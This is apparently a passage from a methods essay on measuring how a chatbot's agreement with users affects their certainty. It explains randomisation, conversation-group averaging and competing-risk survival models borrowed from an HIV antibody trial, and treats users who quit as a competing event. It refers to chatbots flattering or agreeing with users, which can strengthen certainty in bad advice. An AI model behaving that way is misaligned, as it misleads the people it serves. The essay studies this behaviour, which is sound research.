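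An effect estimated at a single turn also applies only to the kinds of conversation in which the researcher randomised. Fresh and Shin give the example of an AI writing "I understand your concern about democratic institutions", which sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after several dismissive replies. They suggest grouping conversation histories by features such as topic or tone and estimating an effect for each group.

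An average over those groups depends on how common each one is. If an agreeing reply adds 0.4 points of certainty in conversations with little agreement so far and 0.1 points in conversations with a lot, the average is 0.25 when the two are equally common. It falls to 0.16 when 80 percent of conversations already contain a lot of agreement, even though the effect within each group hasn't changed.

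Randomising whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees in every reply may make it seem erratic, and people may stop taking either response seriously. Randomising only a few replies per conversation, or randomising whole conversations, would stay closer to how a real product behaves.

### Users who quit

When an outcome is an event, researchers measure how long people go without it. Li, Deng and Zhang (2026), in *Cause-specific structural nested cumulative survival time models for competing risks*, developed g-estimators for such outcomes and applied them to one of the Antibody Mediated Prevention trials. These trials tested whether infusions of an antibody every eight weeks protect people from HIV. The antibody works against only some strains of the virus. Because a participant could catch HIV only once during the trial, infection with one type of strain ruled out infection with the other, which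 makes the two infections competing events.

The model compares the chance of remaining event-free with and without each infusion, one eight-week period at a time. A single assignment is enough to estimate the model because each infusion is assumed to change the risk only until the next one is due. That assumption seems reasonable for an antibody that wears off, but it would be a poor one for agreement, since a month of flattery could still affect what someone does weeks later.

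The instrumental analysis covered 2,642 participants assigned to a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. Over 560 days of follow-up, skipping the high-dose infusions would lead to an estimated 1.2 more infections with susceptible strains per 100 people (95 percent interval 0.1 fewer to 2.4 more). Skipping the low-dose infusions would lead to an estimated 1.0 more (0.3 fewer to 2.3 more). The estimates for resistant strains are close to zero. The direction fits the antibody's expected effect, but every interval includes zero. Correcting for missed infusions changed little, because 79 percent of participants received all ten.

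Li and colleagues couldn't use assignment to the antibody as an instrument for the preventive pills that many participants also took, because the trial was blinded and assignment was unlikely to change whether someone took the pills. They assumed ignorability for that analysis instead.

A chatbot trial could use this kind of model to study how long users take to act on bad advice, with quitting the chatbot as a competing event. But a blunt version that drives away half its users might lead to fewer bad decisions simply because fewer people still ask it for advice. People who quit may also come back, whereas nobody in the HIV trial could become uninfected again.

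Treating quitting as ordinary missing data would be worse. The instrumental analysis assumes that, among people with the same baseline covariates, dropping out is unrelated to the assignment, the doses and the event. That assumption fails if people leave because the chatbot disagrees with them.

When the outcome is certainty, researchers can still survey people who have quit, but they must decide what dose to record for the time afterwards. Recording an agreement rate of zero would treat these people like those whose chatbot rejects everything they say. A count of agreeing replies avoids this, because zero then means only that they received none. However, the chatbot version may also have deprived people who quit of information and company, which can affect their certainty separately from agreement.

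Quitting also changes which people the later effects describe. The second coin flip, in week 2, still gives a fair comparison among the people who remain, because it happens after the others have left. But if people who dislike being contradicted quit in week 1, the effect of agreement in week 2 applies only to those who were still using the chatbot.
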